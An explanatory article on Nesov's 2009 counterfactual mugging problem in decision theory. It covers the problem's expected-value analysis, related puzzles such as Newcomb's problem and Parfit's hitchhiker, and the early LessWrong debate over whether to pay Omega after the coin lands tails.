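# Vladimir Nesov's "Counterfactual Mugging" (2009): the original problem and its early discussion on LessWrong

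## What does Nesov's post ask, and what does it stipulate?

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a short post published on the web forum LessWrong on 19 March 2009. A being that reliably predicts people's decisions asks you for $100 because a coin has landed tails. It tells you that it would have given you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if you are someone who pays on tails. "Counterfactual" means concerning what would have happened had some fact been different. The $10,000 is counterfactual because you could have received it only if the coin had landed heads.

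LessWrong was a few weeks old when Nesov published his post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, had founded it as a community blog. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong*, users could contribute posts and comments and vote up or down. Nesov wrote for readers who knew Yudkowsky's earlier essays. At the top of his post he links to one of them, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), from which he takes his main character and some of his vocabulary.

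The character is Omega, which in Yudkowsky's essay is a superintelligence from another galaxy. It sets people a choice between boxes (Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle) and has predicted their choices correctly on all 100 observed occasions. The essay's motto is that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky holds that if your way of reasoning predictably leaves you poorer than people who choose differently, you should drop it, however respectable it is. He calls a procedure that people cling to anyway a "ritual of cognition".

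The discussion below relies on expected value, which is the sum of a gamble's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5.

### The post, step by step

In "Counterfactual Mugging", Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking you for $100. Nesov writes that whatever you answer, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result", so on this information alone you would obviously keep the money. Omega then tells you that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would have decided if asked, even in a course of events where it never asks. It is also "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", so the toss and the offer were both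 real.

That prediction is the only connection between the two outcomes of the coin toss. On heads, Omega would not ask you for money. It would compute how you would answer if asked, and pay you or not accordingly. On tails, it simply asks. Some commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* missed this and called the story impossible, arguing that if Omega knows you will pay, you cannot refuse. Another pointed out that Omega has not told you what it predicted, and that the story is consistent whichever way you answer.

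Nesov concedes that paying looks absurd from where you now stand. The coin has landed and you will never see the $10,000. But he asks you to look at the deal from before the toss, when both outcomes were open:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are someone who pays | +$10,000 | -$100 | $4,950 |
| You are someone who refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top line is -$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. This treats every dollar as worth the same to you, a simplification that is harmless here. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up post of July 2009, the forum user MBlume wrote the condition with utilities in place of dollars, as 0.5 × U(-$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0, where U measures how much a gain or loss matters to you. The condition holds for anyone who would mind losing $100 less than they would welcome gaining $10,000, which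 is nearly everybody.

Had you known about the game beforehand, you could have made a precommitment, a step taken in advance that binds or penalises your later choice. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. On tails, refusing would then cost you $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so you would pay. Omega would foresee this, so the gamble would be worth $4,950 to you. LessWrong's reference entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, reports general agreement that you should precommit if you can, and that people disagree only about the case where you did not.

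Nesov describes that case. You learn about the game and its result at the same time, and at that point, whether Omega gets your $100 depends only on your own "ritual of cognition". He ends by asking whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning".

This question was awkward for readers brought up on Yudkowsky's motto. On tails, the refuser is certain to end up $100 richer than the payer, so if winning means having more money at the end, the refuser has won. Nesov explained in the comments that he had designed the puzzle so that the decision he believed correct would look like losing. In other puzzles, he wrote, you can pretend that your choice fixes the past or what other agents do, and then pick whatever comes out best. Here you pick the worst available outcome and have to find the standpoint from which it was the best. So Nesov leaned towards paying,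 although the post leaves the question open.

### The escapes that Nesov closes

The stipulation that nothing else will happen differently rules out paying the $100 for the sake of reputation or gratitude, or from fear of reprisal. A variant from the comment thread shows how much this matters. Two tickets are left in a $10,000 draw, and while you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one of them for you. It loses, and Bob would like his money back. Some commenters would readily repay him. Others answered that repaying Bob is an investment in the friendship and encourages him to do you another favour, neither of which applies to Omega. Bob's case also differs because nothing in it makes a winning ticket depend on your readiness to pay for a losing one.

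Because Omega is honest, you can't refuse on the grounds that it never tossed the coin or never offered the $10,000. Because you had no warning, you can't have made the side contract beforehand.

The remaining exclusions are in a postscript, and Nesov added at least one of them in response to a comment. The commenter wrote that the answer depended entirely on whether there would be more coin flips, because if so, paying now could be like buying an asset, with a small loss now and larger gains later. Nesov replied that there are no iterations and that Omega leaves your galaxy as soon as the transaction is over, and said he had added this to the postscript. The commenter then concluded that there was no incentive to pay without a second round, since zero is better than a negative number.

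Nesov also rules out an appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the coin toss depends on such an event, the coin lands heads in half of the branches, and there a version of you collects $10,000 because you are the sort of person who pays. Your willingness to pay $100 would then benefit someone real. One commenter recommended paying for that reason, as a sacrifice for the team of your other selves. In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches, and tells you not to care about the small fraction where it doesn't. He told a commenter that he wanted to rule out the excuse that another real you gets the money.

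This follows a habit of argument on LessWrong. The LessWrong Wiki's *Least convenient possible world* describes it as considering an idea in a world where every circumstance works against your objections, to see whether they still hold. If repetition was your only reason for paying, removing the repetition shows you that.

### A fair coin that always lands tails

One commenter objected to the postscript, arguing that a coin that lands tails in nearly every branch is not fair and that Nesov's question was therefore incoherent. Other commenters replied that fairness describes what you know about the coin, not the coin itself. For example, the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi is either odd in every branch or even in every branch, and anyone with enough time could work out which. Until someone does, betting on whether it is odd or even is equivalent to betting on a fair coin toss.

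Omega's foreknowledge doesn't change the calculation either, as long as the coin is 50/50 from your point of view before Omega tells you the result. Omega could even say that it will toss the coin a thousand years from now, that it already knows the coin will land tails, and ask for the $100 today.

A commenter added an important condition, that Omega's decision to play must not depend on its foresight. If Omega approached people only when it foresaw tails, nobody would ever collect $10,000, and anyone disposed to pay would lose $100 at every meeting. Elsewhere in the thread, a reader argued that Omega could even choose every result, as long as you have no reason to shift the odds in either direction. Someone replied by asking why a being that can predict people, and presumably wants money, would ever toss a coin that was going to land heads. A greedy Omega would give you a reason to shift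 the odds, but the problem works because Nesov gives Omega no motive.

The 0.5 is still odd, because you never knew about this toss without also knowing how it fell. One commenter observed that they had not known any coin would be flipped before Omega turned up, and MBlume asked in a follow-up post where the 0.5s in the calculation came from. The sensible reading is that 0.5 is the probability you would have assigned if someone had described the deal but withheld the result. If you keep using it after hearing "tails", you are declining to update, that is, to revise your probabilities on new information. The two sides disagree mostly about whether you may do that.

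### How accurate does Omega have to be?

Nesov writes that Omega can predict your decision but doesn't say how often its predictions are right. The later reference entry calls Omega "a perfect predictor", which is a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

Let Omega be right with probability q, whether you are a payer or a refuser. A payer loses $100 on tails and on heads collects $10,000 with probability q:

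0.5 × (-$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = 5,000q - 50

A refuser loses nothing on tails, and on heads collects $10,000 only when Omega gets it wrong:

0.5 × (1 - q) × $10,000 = 5,000(1 - q)

Paying is the better policy when 5,000q - 50 exceeds 5,000 - 5,000q, or when Omega's accuracy, q, exceeds 0.505. With a perfect Omega, paying yields $4,950 on average and refusing yields $0. At 90 per cent accuracy, the averages are $4,450 for paying and $500 for refusing. At 50 per cent, when Omega is guessing, they are $2,450 and $2,500, so refusing is better by $50, the average amount a payer hands over. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* reached the same 50.5 per cent threshold for Newcomb's problem with payoffs in the same ratio of 100 to 1.

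A good track record is not enough by itself, though, because the prediction has to vary with the decision you actually make. An Omega that predicts "pays" for everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time if nine people in ten pay. But refusers would collect on heads just as payers do, so refusing would be better. If Omega is right about payers with probability a and about refusers with probability b, paying is better when a + b > 1.01. This Omega, with a = 1 and b = 0, falls just short. One commenter similarly pointed out that if Omega merely read something you once posted on LessWrong, you can't infer its prediction from your decision today.

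These figures all apply to someone choosing before the toss. After tails, paying costs $100 even when q is 1, so no degree of accuracy can settle Nesov's question.

### Doubting that it is Omega

Several readers understandably got stuck on how you would tell Omega from a drunk in a bar. One thought the story less likely than waking up with a blue tentacle for a right arm, and would have concluded that the stranger was lying.

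Another commenter calculated that, before the toss, a policy of paying brings an expected $5,000 from a genuine Omega and costs an expected $50, so it is worthwhile if you think there is at least a 1 per cent chance that Omega is both accurate and honest. This assumes that an impostor would toss a coin too. A con man would report tails every time, which raises the break-even chance to 100/5,050, or about 2 per cent. Either probability is high for a stranger who claims to be Omega. The commenter also noted that an impostor can promise $1,000,000 as easily as $10,000, so a bigger prize should not reassure you.

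The defenders did not dispute this, but answered that the problem stipulates justified trust, since you know for good reason that you are dealing with Omega. When to believe a stranger's claims is a separate question from what to do once you rightly believe them. Yudkowsky suggested picturing a world where Omega is a familiar part of the environment, with a long record of keeping such promises, so that believing in it does not make you insane. According to LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky held that most people say yes when Omega regularly poses such questions. That result calls for some caution, because people who regularly get offers from Omega can hope for another round, which Nesov had ruled out.

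One supporter of paying plausibly suggested that the doubt persists because being told to assume you believe something is different from believing it. The suspicion that serves people well in everyday life stays in the background while they consult their intuitions.

### The argument that you may be the prediction

One argument for paying, made by a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, starts from the claim that Omega must emulate you to predict you perfectly. It runs a copy of your mind, tells the copy that the coin came up tails, and watches what the copy does. The copy hears and thinks the same things you do, so when Omega asks you for $100, you cannot know that you are not the copy. If you are, your answer decides whether the real you receives $10,000.

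Suppose Omega runs the copy only when the coin lands heads. Then, when you are asked to pay, you are equally likely to be the copy on heads or the real person on tails. Paying has an even chance of earning the real you $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100, so the expected gain is again $4,950. You don't need to evaluate the choice from before the toss, because paying is an ordinary good bet when you are uncertain which one you are.

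Paying is a good bet if you care what happens to the person outside. One commenter partly accepted this argument. They would pay, but only because they value the welfare of others, and they remained unconvinced that paying counts as winning for someone who doesn't value it.

A more basic problem is that the argument requires a conscious copy of you, while Nesov's post says only that Omega can compute the counterfactual truth. When another reader worried that Omega was creating and killing duplicates of people, the reply was that Omega might calculate the decision alone, without building a mind that matters morally, perhaps just by checking which decision theory you follow. People often predict one another this way, as when a chess player who knows that you always recapture predicts your move without simulating your inner life. If Omega's method involves no conscious copy, then hearing the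 request proves that you are the real person and that the coin really fell tails, so the argument no longer applies. It addresses a version of the problem in which the $100 may still do some good, but Nesov stipulated that it cannot.

### Causality and free will

Some readers rejected all problems of this kind. One complained that once you break causality, reasoning that relies on it stops working, and that any mathematical model of a predictor like Omega will be inconsistent.

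But the story involves no backward causation. You have a settled way of deciding, and Omega studies it and acts on what it learns. A commenter gave the example of an agent written as a Python program. Under normal physics, anyone with more computing power can read the source code and determine what the program will output. The critic countered with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can predict the behavior of every possible program. The reply was that this is true, but many particular programs are predictable, and Omega only has to predict you.

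The critic did raise one difficult case, that of a person who decides by tossing a coin. If the toss is truly random, Omega can know only the odds. A commenter recalled that in the original form of Newcomb's problem, Omega leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, but Nesov gives no rule for this case.

The worry about free will was that if Omega already knows what you will do, you can't really be choosing. A commenter answered with the example of an office worker whose attendance record is 99.99 per cent. You can confidently predict that this person will come in tomorrow, yet nobody would say they have no choice. The rejoinder was that people can defy a prediction once they hear it, so a worker who is told they will come in may stay home to be awkward. This ability to defy predictions may well be what people mean by free will, but it doesn't affect Nesov's problem, because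 Omega never announces what it predicted.

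## How does it differ from Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and Drescher's cases?

Counterfactual mugging belongs to a family of puzzles in which someone rewards people for being disposed to make a sacrifice. By the time they have to make it, doing so can no longer cause the reward. In the best-known older puzzles, people who would make the sacrifice still end up better off in the actual world than people who wouldn't. In Nesov's problem, people who are asked to pay and do so end up worse off than those who refuse.

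### Newcomb's problem

Nesov took Omega from Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which describes a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Omega puts two boxes, A and B, in front of you and flies away. You can take both boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

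In Newcomb's problem, the costly choice is to leave the $1,000 behind. If Omega predicts accurately, people who leave it get $1,000,000, and people who take both boxes get $1,000. Defenders of taking both reply that Omega has already put the $1,000,000 in box B or left it empty, and either way the other box adds $1,000. The problem is hard because they compare two acts with the contents of box B held fixed, their opponents compare two kinds of people, and the two comparisons give opposite answers.

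When the coin lands tails in Nesov's problem, evidential and causal reasoning both favour refusing to pay. People who pay are $100 poorer than people who refuse, and if you hold fixed everything Omega has done, paying costs you $100 and brings no benefit in the actual world.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* approached Newcomb's problem by pretending that the contents of the boxes change to match your choice, then picking the option with the best result. This trick did not seem to work in Nesov's case, where you already know how the coin landed. The commenter wondered whether that knowledge made the difference, and whether you should also take both of Newcomb's boxes if you could see inside them.

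### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker comes from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around is a stranger. You can't pay now, so you promise a large reward if the stranger drives you home. But you cannot lie convincingly, and you never do what would be worse for you. Paying once you were home would be worse for you, so you would not pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves you there. In Yudkowsky's July 2009 retelling, you are rescued only if you would pay $100 once home, and otherwise you die in the desert.

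A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* mentioned the hitchhiker in passing, observing that the deal looks worthwhile in advance, but your motive for paying is gone by the time you have to pay. This is true of both problems, but the hitchhiker who pays got home alive because they are someone who pays, while Nesov's payer has received nothing from Omega and never will.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is closer in one respect, because the reward also depends on a state of mind. An eccentric billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the billionaire pays you in the morning. You are then free not to drink. But you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink once you have been paid, so it is hard to see how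 you could sincerely intend to.

One commenter called Nesov's problem "conceptually identical" to Kavka's toxin puzzle, with the intention to drink replaced by being the sort of person who Omega would predict will pay. A reply fairly described Kavka's version as "unnecessarily mental". Kavka's billionaire rewards the intention alone, so the best plan is to intend at midnight to drink the toxin and change your mind the next morning. This wouldn't work with Omega, who predicts the act itself. The problems also differ in who receives the money. Anyone who drinks the toxin after passing the scan already has the million, which is worth a day's illness, while the person Omega asks to pay has lost the coin toss and gets nothing.

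### Transparent boxes

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, discussed a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He restated it at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk published on LessWrong as *Transcript: "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation"*. Before you arrive, the predictor simulates what you would do if you saw $1,000,000 in the large box. It puts the million there only if, in the simulation, you take just the large box and leave the $1,000.

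If you see the million, Drescher advises leaving the visible $1,000, even though taking it looks like a free gain. This is because only people who would leave it ever see the million. Someone who would take both boxes finds the large one empty and gets $1,000.

Drescher later clarified on LessWrong that the predictor foresees what you would do if you saw the million, not what you will actually do. The rules allow someone to perversely take both boxes when the large one is full but only the large one when it is empty. Such a person therefore finds the large box empty and leaves with nothing.

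In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational here, although people who take one mostly end up richer. On this view, their wealth shows only that the predictor gave them more to choose from, which is a serious objection to judging choices by who ends up richer. But anyone who does judge that way can answer the commenter's question by saying that knowing the outcome is not what sets Nesov's case apart, since you know the outcome here too and a disposition to give up money still leaves you richer.

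With an accurate predictor, the results in the actual world are:

| Problem | Costly choice | People who would make it | People who wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker ($100 version) | Pay the driver | Alive, $100 poorer | Dead in the desert |
| Kavka's toxin | Drink it | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $0 |
| Transparent boxes | Leave the visible $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
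| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Pay Omega | -$100 | $0 |

### Who gets the benefit

LessWrong's reference entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes this difference with terms from a later post, Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an "all-upside" case, following the policy that looked best beforehand gives you a better result in the situation you are in. In a "mixed-upside" case, the benefits go to other possible selves. The entry classes Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside.

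The phrase "other possible selves" can mislead, because it suggests that someone really is spending the $10,000. A commenter under Nesov's post insisted that "there is no alternative self", only a part of your imperfect model of the world, and that the laws of physics may never have allowed such a self to exist. Nesov's postscript also suggests that nobody receives the benefit after the coin lands tails.

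A small change to the rules makes always paying better than never paying, however the coin lands. According to the reference entry, Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently proposed a version in which Omega asks for $100 on both heads and tails, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and someone who never pays gets nothing. But someone who would pay on heads and refuse on tails collects $10,000 after tails without paying anything. So paying after tails does not earn you the money you receive after tails, unless your answers on the two sides have to match.

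### Acting for the sake of what you cannot cause

Drescher's argument for leaving the $1,000 begins with a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of physics fix everything that happens. In his talk, he imagines an agent there with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent should still work out what would happen if it moved each way, and move accordingly. Choosing consists of that computation, which is worth doing even though its result is predetermined, just as it is worth adding up a list of numbers whose sum is already fixed.

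He then defines a property, P, of the whole state of the universe at a moment. P is true of a state if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. Suppose that, on a whim, he would like P to have been true a billion years ago. He need only raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but P was true if and only if he raises it. So it would be silly to keep his hand down on the grounds that he can't affect the past.

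Newcomb's problem relies on the same link. If you take one box, the predictor examined a universe whose state led to that choice, and so put in the million. People who favour taking both boxes may complain that the game punishes rationality, like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the exam-taker doesn't know the exam is rigged, whereas you know the game is and can take that into account.

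Drescher extends the reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. If both players solve the same problem correctly, they reach the same answer, so each can cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation. Drescher concedes that he knows of no satisfactory treatment of players who are not perfectly rational.

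One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* thought Nesov's problem was just the prisoner's dilemma, with the two outcomes of the coin toss in place of the two prisoners. Another replied that in Nesov's problem only one of the two has a non-obvious choice to make. Also, the other prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma is real, and their cooperation earns you real money.

That second difference limits how far Drescher's argument applies. After tails, if you were to refuse, Omega would not have paid you on heads, and the link between your choice and Omega's prediction is as good as in Newcomb's problem. But when Drescher raises his hand, P was in fact true, and when he leaves the $1,000, the million is in fact in the box. If you pay Omega, you act for the sake of a payment that you know it never made. Drescher also defends his advice about the transparent boxes by noting that people who accept it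 fare better, whereas people who pay Omega after tails fare worse than those who refuse.

The "Related to" line at the top of Nesov's post also names Yudkowsky's *Can Counterfactuals Be True?* (2008), which is about whether a claim such as "Omega would have paid" can be true. Its example is whether someone else would have shot President Kennedy if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't, which nobody can observe. Yudkowsky answers that once you fix a procedure for constructing the altered history, such as removing Oswald from 1963 and running events forward, the result depends on facts about the real world, including whether there was a conspiracy. In the same way, whether Omega would have paid you depends on its rule and on how you actually decide. This makes sense of Nesov's statement that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth", but it doesn't give you a reason to pay Omega $100.

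### Who thought of it first?

*Good and Real* has another case that does go as far as Nesov's. On LessWrong, Drescher called it the "dual-simulation" version of Newcomb's problem. Two simulations and a random event help determine what you find. You find the large box empty and can deduce how the random event turned out. Drescher argues that you should still give up the $1,000, for the sake of the larger sum you would have received if the event had gone the other way and you were someone who gives it up. He keeps using the original probabilities even after learning the result, and recommends doing so in everyday situations too. Like some of Nesov's commenters, he finds the sacrifice easier to justify if the random event is quantum and the other outcome is real.

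This resemblance may explain a confusion in August 2009. Commenting on Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky referred to "Drescher's(?) Counterfactual Mugging". Wei Dai replied that Nesov had come up with both the problem and the idea of solving it by not updating, and that he would assume Yudkowsky had misremembered unless someone could find the problem in Drescher's book. Drescher then pointed to section 6.3 of the book, and said that Nesov's version "nicely streamlines the scenario". It needs only one simulation, and Omega simply tells you how the coin fell. Nesov therefore deserves the credit for counterfactual mugging, but Drescher had published a more complicated problem with the same structure three years earlier.

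The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described another precursor in 2007, a puzzle he got from Josh von Korff. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can choose to give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a penny if they had met a beggar instead. Easwaran noted that keeping the penny seems intuitively right for a selfish traveller facing a beggar, but the decision protocol he was discussing, designed to have the highest expected value overall, recommends giving it. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that von Korff "reinvents" Nesov's problem, although Easwaran's account is two years older than Nesov's post.

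The important difference is that the traveller goes out every day. Suppose that beggars and gods are equally common and a gold coin is worth 100 pennies. After ten days, the chance of having met no god is 1 in 1,024. A traveller who always gives and has met at least one god has received at least 100 pennies' worth of gold and given away at most nine pennies. Generous travellers almost certainly end up richer in the actual world, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

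Whether this gives you a reason to hand over today's penny is less clear, because the god goes by what you would have done that day, not by your record. One commenter made this point about a repeated version of Nesov's game, arguing that you can refuse now and still cooperate later because Omega doesn't consider your past decisions. Another replied that whatever reasoning leads you to refuse today will probably lead you to refuse next time. If so, refusing is at least a bad sign about your future income.

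Readers disagreed about which version was more useful. One preferred the beggar and the god, because a real agent has to make many decisions and can hope for better luck next time. Another objected that the encounters must end someday. On the last day, no future encounter can justify paying, so Omega will predict a refusal. Nothing you do the day before can change that, so there is no reason to pay then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The first commenter answered that they would never be sure which encounter was the last. That answer doesn't apply to Nesov's version, because his postscript rules out a second encounter.

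## Did the first commenters find a reason to pay after tails?

Nesov rules out a second encounter, so any reason to pay has to come from the first one. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* wrote that, with so many restrictions, they could see no reason to pay, and asked what they were missing. The forum user MBlume replied with a different meeting, in which Omega apologises and explains that it would have given you $10,000, but has worked out that you would have refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Before the toss you can't tell which meeting is coming, so you should already want to be that person. MBlume concluded that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X".

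Set out as an argument, this becomes:

1. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays on tails.
2. Being someone who pays on tails means paying when the coin lands tails and Omega asks.
3. So when Omega asks, you should pay.

One commenter objected that the imagined regret would also justify accepting a bad deal. If the amounts were swapped, Omega would apologise for not giving you $100, because you would have refused to hand over $10,000. You would regret that too, yet before a fair toss the swapped deal has an expected value of -$4,950, and you would be right to turn it down. The reply was that whether to accept depends on how often each case comes up. If Omega asked for the $10,000 only once in a billion times, and otherwise paid $100 to anyone who would have handed it over, you would want to be willing. So the first premise is supported by the average over both results, and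 regret after heads is just a vivid reminder of one of them.

The second premise is nearly true by definition because, as another reader observed, if you don't do X when Y happens, you aren't the sort of person who does. The argument is weakest in the step to the conclusion, because you would have wished to be the sort of person who pays when you could still win $10,000. Someone who has just heard "tails" can agree that they would have had that wish but deny that it gives them a reason to pay now.

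### MBlume's rule

MBlume tried to close this gap with a rule that he should take any action his past self would have precommitted to, "given perfect knowledge, and my current preferences". Anyone who follows the rule gets the benefit of a precommitment without signing a contract or knowing about the game beforehand.

MBlume soon saw a problem with the words "perfect knowledge". Your past self has to know about Omega's game, or it would have nothing to precommit to. But perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss, and a past self who knew the coin would land tails would not have promised to pay. MBlume remained sure that paying was right, but had trouble working out "what worlds the agent is summing over, and by what rules".

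He then suggested that it might be enough if your past self could have learned some fact that would have made him precommit to paying. One such fact is that Omega was about to play. But your past self could also have learned that the coin would land tails, which would have made him commit to refusing, so the amended rule supports both answers. To get only the answer MBlume wanted, you have to tell your past self about the game but not the result, and the rule gives no reason for withholding the result.

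Another commenter thought this was crucial. They would want to have committed to refusing if they judged by what they would know when Omega asked, but to paying if they judged by what they would have known before the toss. They asked which knowledge to use. The information you actually have seemed to them the natural choice, and it also leaves you with more money.

In his final version, which doesn't mention knowledge, MBlume proposed that "What would you do in situation X?" and "What would you like to precommit to doing in situation X?" should be the same question for a rational agent. A critic answered that X differs between the two questions, since you make the attractive promise before you know the result. This is only partly right, because you can promise to pay if the coin lands tails and Omega asks, which is exactly the situation Nesov describes. X is then the same in both questions,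 but you know less when you promise than when you pay.

A commenter who liked the new wording explained it as a demand for consistency, meaning that before situation X arises, you should plan to do whatever you would decide to do in X. But someone who would refuse to pay can meet that demand by planning to refuse all along. Judged before the toss, that plan gives up an expected $4,950, but it is consistent. Consistency is therefore a reason to pay only if you already accept that you should keep the view you had before the toss.

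### An agent that can rewrite itself

Another argument came from a commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky, since a later comment refers to "Eliezer's reasoning" about self-modifying agents. The commenter wrote that any agent that doesn't pay in situations like this one will modify itself so that it does. They said they worked on AI, particularly on decision systems that are stable when they modify themselves, and didn't think decision theories that lead agents to abandon them were worth much of their time. The standard here is reflective consistency, which a decision theory meets if an agent using it would not want to replace it.

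Someone worried that an agent would need many special cases to handle Omega. The reply was that needing special cases is a sign of inconsistency, and that the agent should always do what it would have precommitted to doing.

The argument works well for an agent that thinks about such games before the coin lands. By rewriting itself to pay, it gains $4,950 on average for each game it meets. But an agent that first considers the matter after hearing "tails" would lose $100 by rewriting itself and gain nothing, so it would leave itself as it is. Nesov puts you in this second position. One commenter agreed that someone writing an AI today should make it pay, since the coin could still land heads, but that a person who first faces the decision after tails should not pay.

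Another commenter pointed out that a reader of Nesov's post is in the programmer's position, because no coin has landed yet. The reader can resolve now to pay if the situation ever arises, and the resolution is worth $4,950 multiplied by the small probability that it will. Someone replied that they would gladly make this resolution today. But if Omega surprised them before they had thought about it, paying would cost $100 at once and could earn money only in later games, so they would want at least a 2 per cent chance of another game ($100 is about 2 per cent of $4,950). Nesov's version rules out another game, so this person would refuse if Omega surprised them.

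Even if you make the resolution in time, you may not keep it. A commenter complained that their only motive for committing was the hope of $10,000, which disappears just when they need it. Nesov's side contract would still work on tails because the $1,000 penalty would still apply, but merely wishing to be bound gives you no such incentive. The defenders answered that Omega needs no contract, because your way of deciding is a fact about you that it can read whether or not you promised anything. That explains why people who would pay on tails receive the $10,000 on heads, but it doesn't give them a motive to pay once the coin has landed tails.

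### Wanting to precommit, and refusing anyway

The day after Nesov's post, a user called topynate developed this objection in *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009). topynate begins by agreeing that precommitting is worth $4,950 multiplied by the probability that Omega appears. If you can only make it likely that you will pay, the value shrinks in proportion, so you should commit as firmly as you can.

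The post then describes a world in which it is hard to find an excuse not to pay. Omega exists, has never broken its word and has never predicted wrongly. It meets nobody twice, and it doesn't simulate anyone, so you can't be a copy inside its prediction. One night it appears at topynate's bedside, announces tails and asks for the money. As a test, topynate demands the shortest proof that settles whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Omega supplies one and confirms that the decision will have no other consequences. Until Omega began to say "tails", topynate had wanted to be someone who would pay, but now topynate keeps the $100.

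The agent's utility covers different outcomes at different times. Before the toss, it includes the chance of $10,000 on heads. After tails, that term drops out, leaving -$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Topynate sets this out with the Bellman equation, a standard formula for planning in stages, which values each act by what can still follow from it. An agent that plans this way will predictably change its mind once it hears the result. In the comments, topynate wrote that "the quote from MBlume is just wrong", because a rational agent can want to precommit to an action without performing it when the time comes.

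To avoid this, topynate argues, you must either make refusal impossible before the toss or arrange beforehand to prefer paying. To make refusal impossible, you could give an intermediary access to your bank account and orders to pay Omega whatever happens. To make yourself prefer paying, you could leave $1,000 with someone who returns it only if you pay, but then the money is tied up whether or not Omega appears. You could also alter your brain so that paying brings pleasure worth more than $100, but nobody knows how. Since Omega turns up unannounced at the bedside, topynate concludes that people probably can't bind themselves in the required way. The post still ends with topynate trying to, by pledging to buy every member of LessWrong a beer after any failure to pay a slightly more accommodating Omega.

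This is the early discussion's best argument for refusing, because it explains why someone who accepts the payers' whole calculation might still keep the money. It assumes that a rational agent cares only about outcomes that are still possible, and anyone who thinks you should pay rejects that assumption. But people ordinarily plan this way, so the payers need a reason for making an exception.

### Nuclear deterrence

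A commenter called Annoyance was amazed that people were giving so much thought to something so improbable. A user called brianm answered that the problem closely resembles mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Retaliating once the enemy has launched corresponds to paying $100 after tails, because it kills millions of civilians and helps nobody. The reward is that an enemy who expects retaliation doesn't attack. Bluffing might fail, since the enemy may have spies, truth drugs or methods you haven't thought of. So brianm concluded that the only sure way to pass every test is to be someone who really would retaliate.

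topynate suggested that a government could benefit by pretending to be less rational than it is. According to brianm, pretence becomes riskier as the enemy gets better at detecting it, and governments therefore choose officers who really will fire. They run drills that the officers believe to be real, and remove anyone who holds back. Topynate was struck by the idea that a government might rationally rebuild itself around people who would act irrationally.

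The comparison with deterrence shows that ordinary institutions have reason to bind themselves, but the reward arises differently in Nesov's problem. A credible threat to retaliate makes an attack less likely, so the state may never have to carry it out, whereas being willing to pay Omega doesn't make the coin less likely to land tails. Deterrence therefore resembles the older puzzles, in which being disposed to accept a loss usually leaves the agent better off. The state is only in the position of someone who has heard "tails" once deterrence has failed.

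The commenter brianm conceded that if his future self thinks rationally, "he will indeed come to the conclusion that he should not pay". He therefore wanted to make paying automatic, and believed he had already done so by thinking the problem through. As evidence, he said he had sometimes carried out threats against his own interest because he had made them. Topynate agreed that people seem to have such a mechanism, which makes them feel good about following through and bad about backing down. If it's strong enough, you still have a motive to pay after the coin lands tails. But then you pay because backing down would feel worse than losing $100, and someone without that feeling still has no reason to pay.

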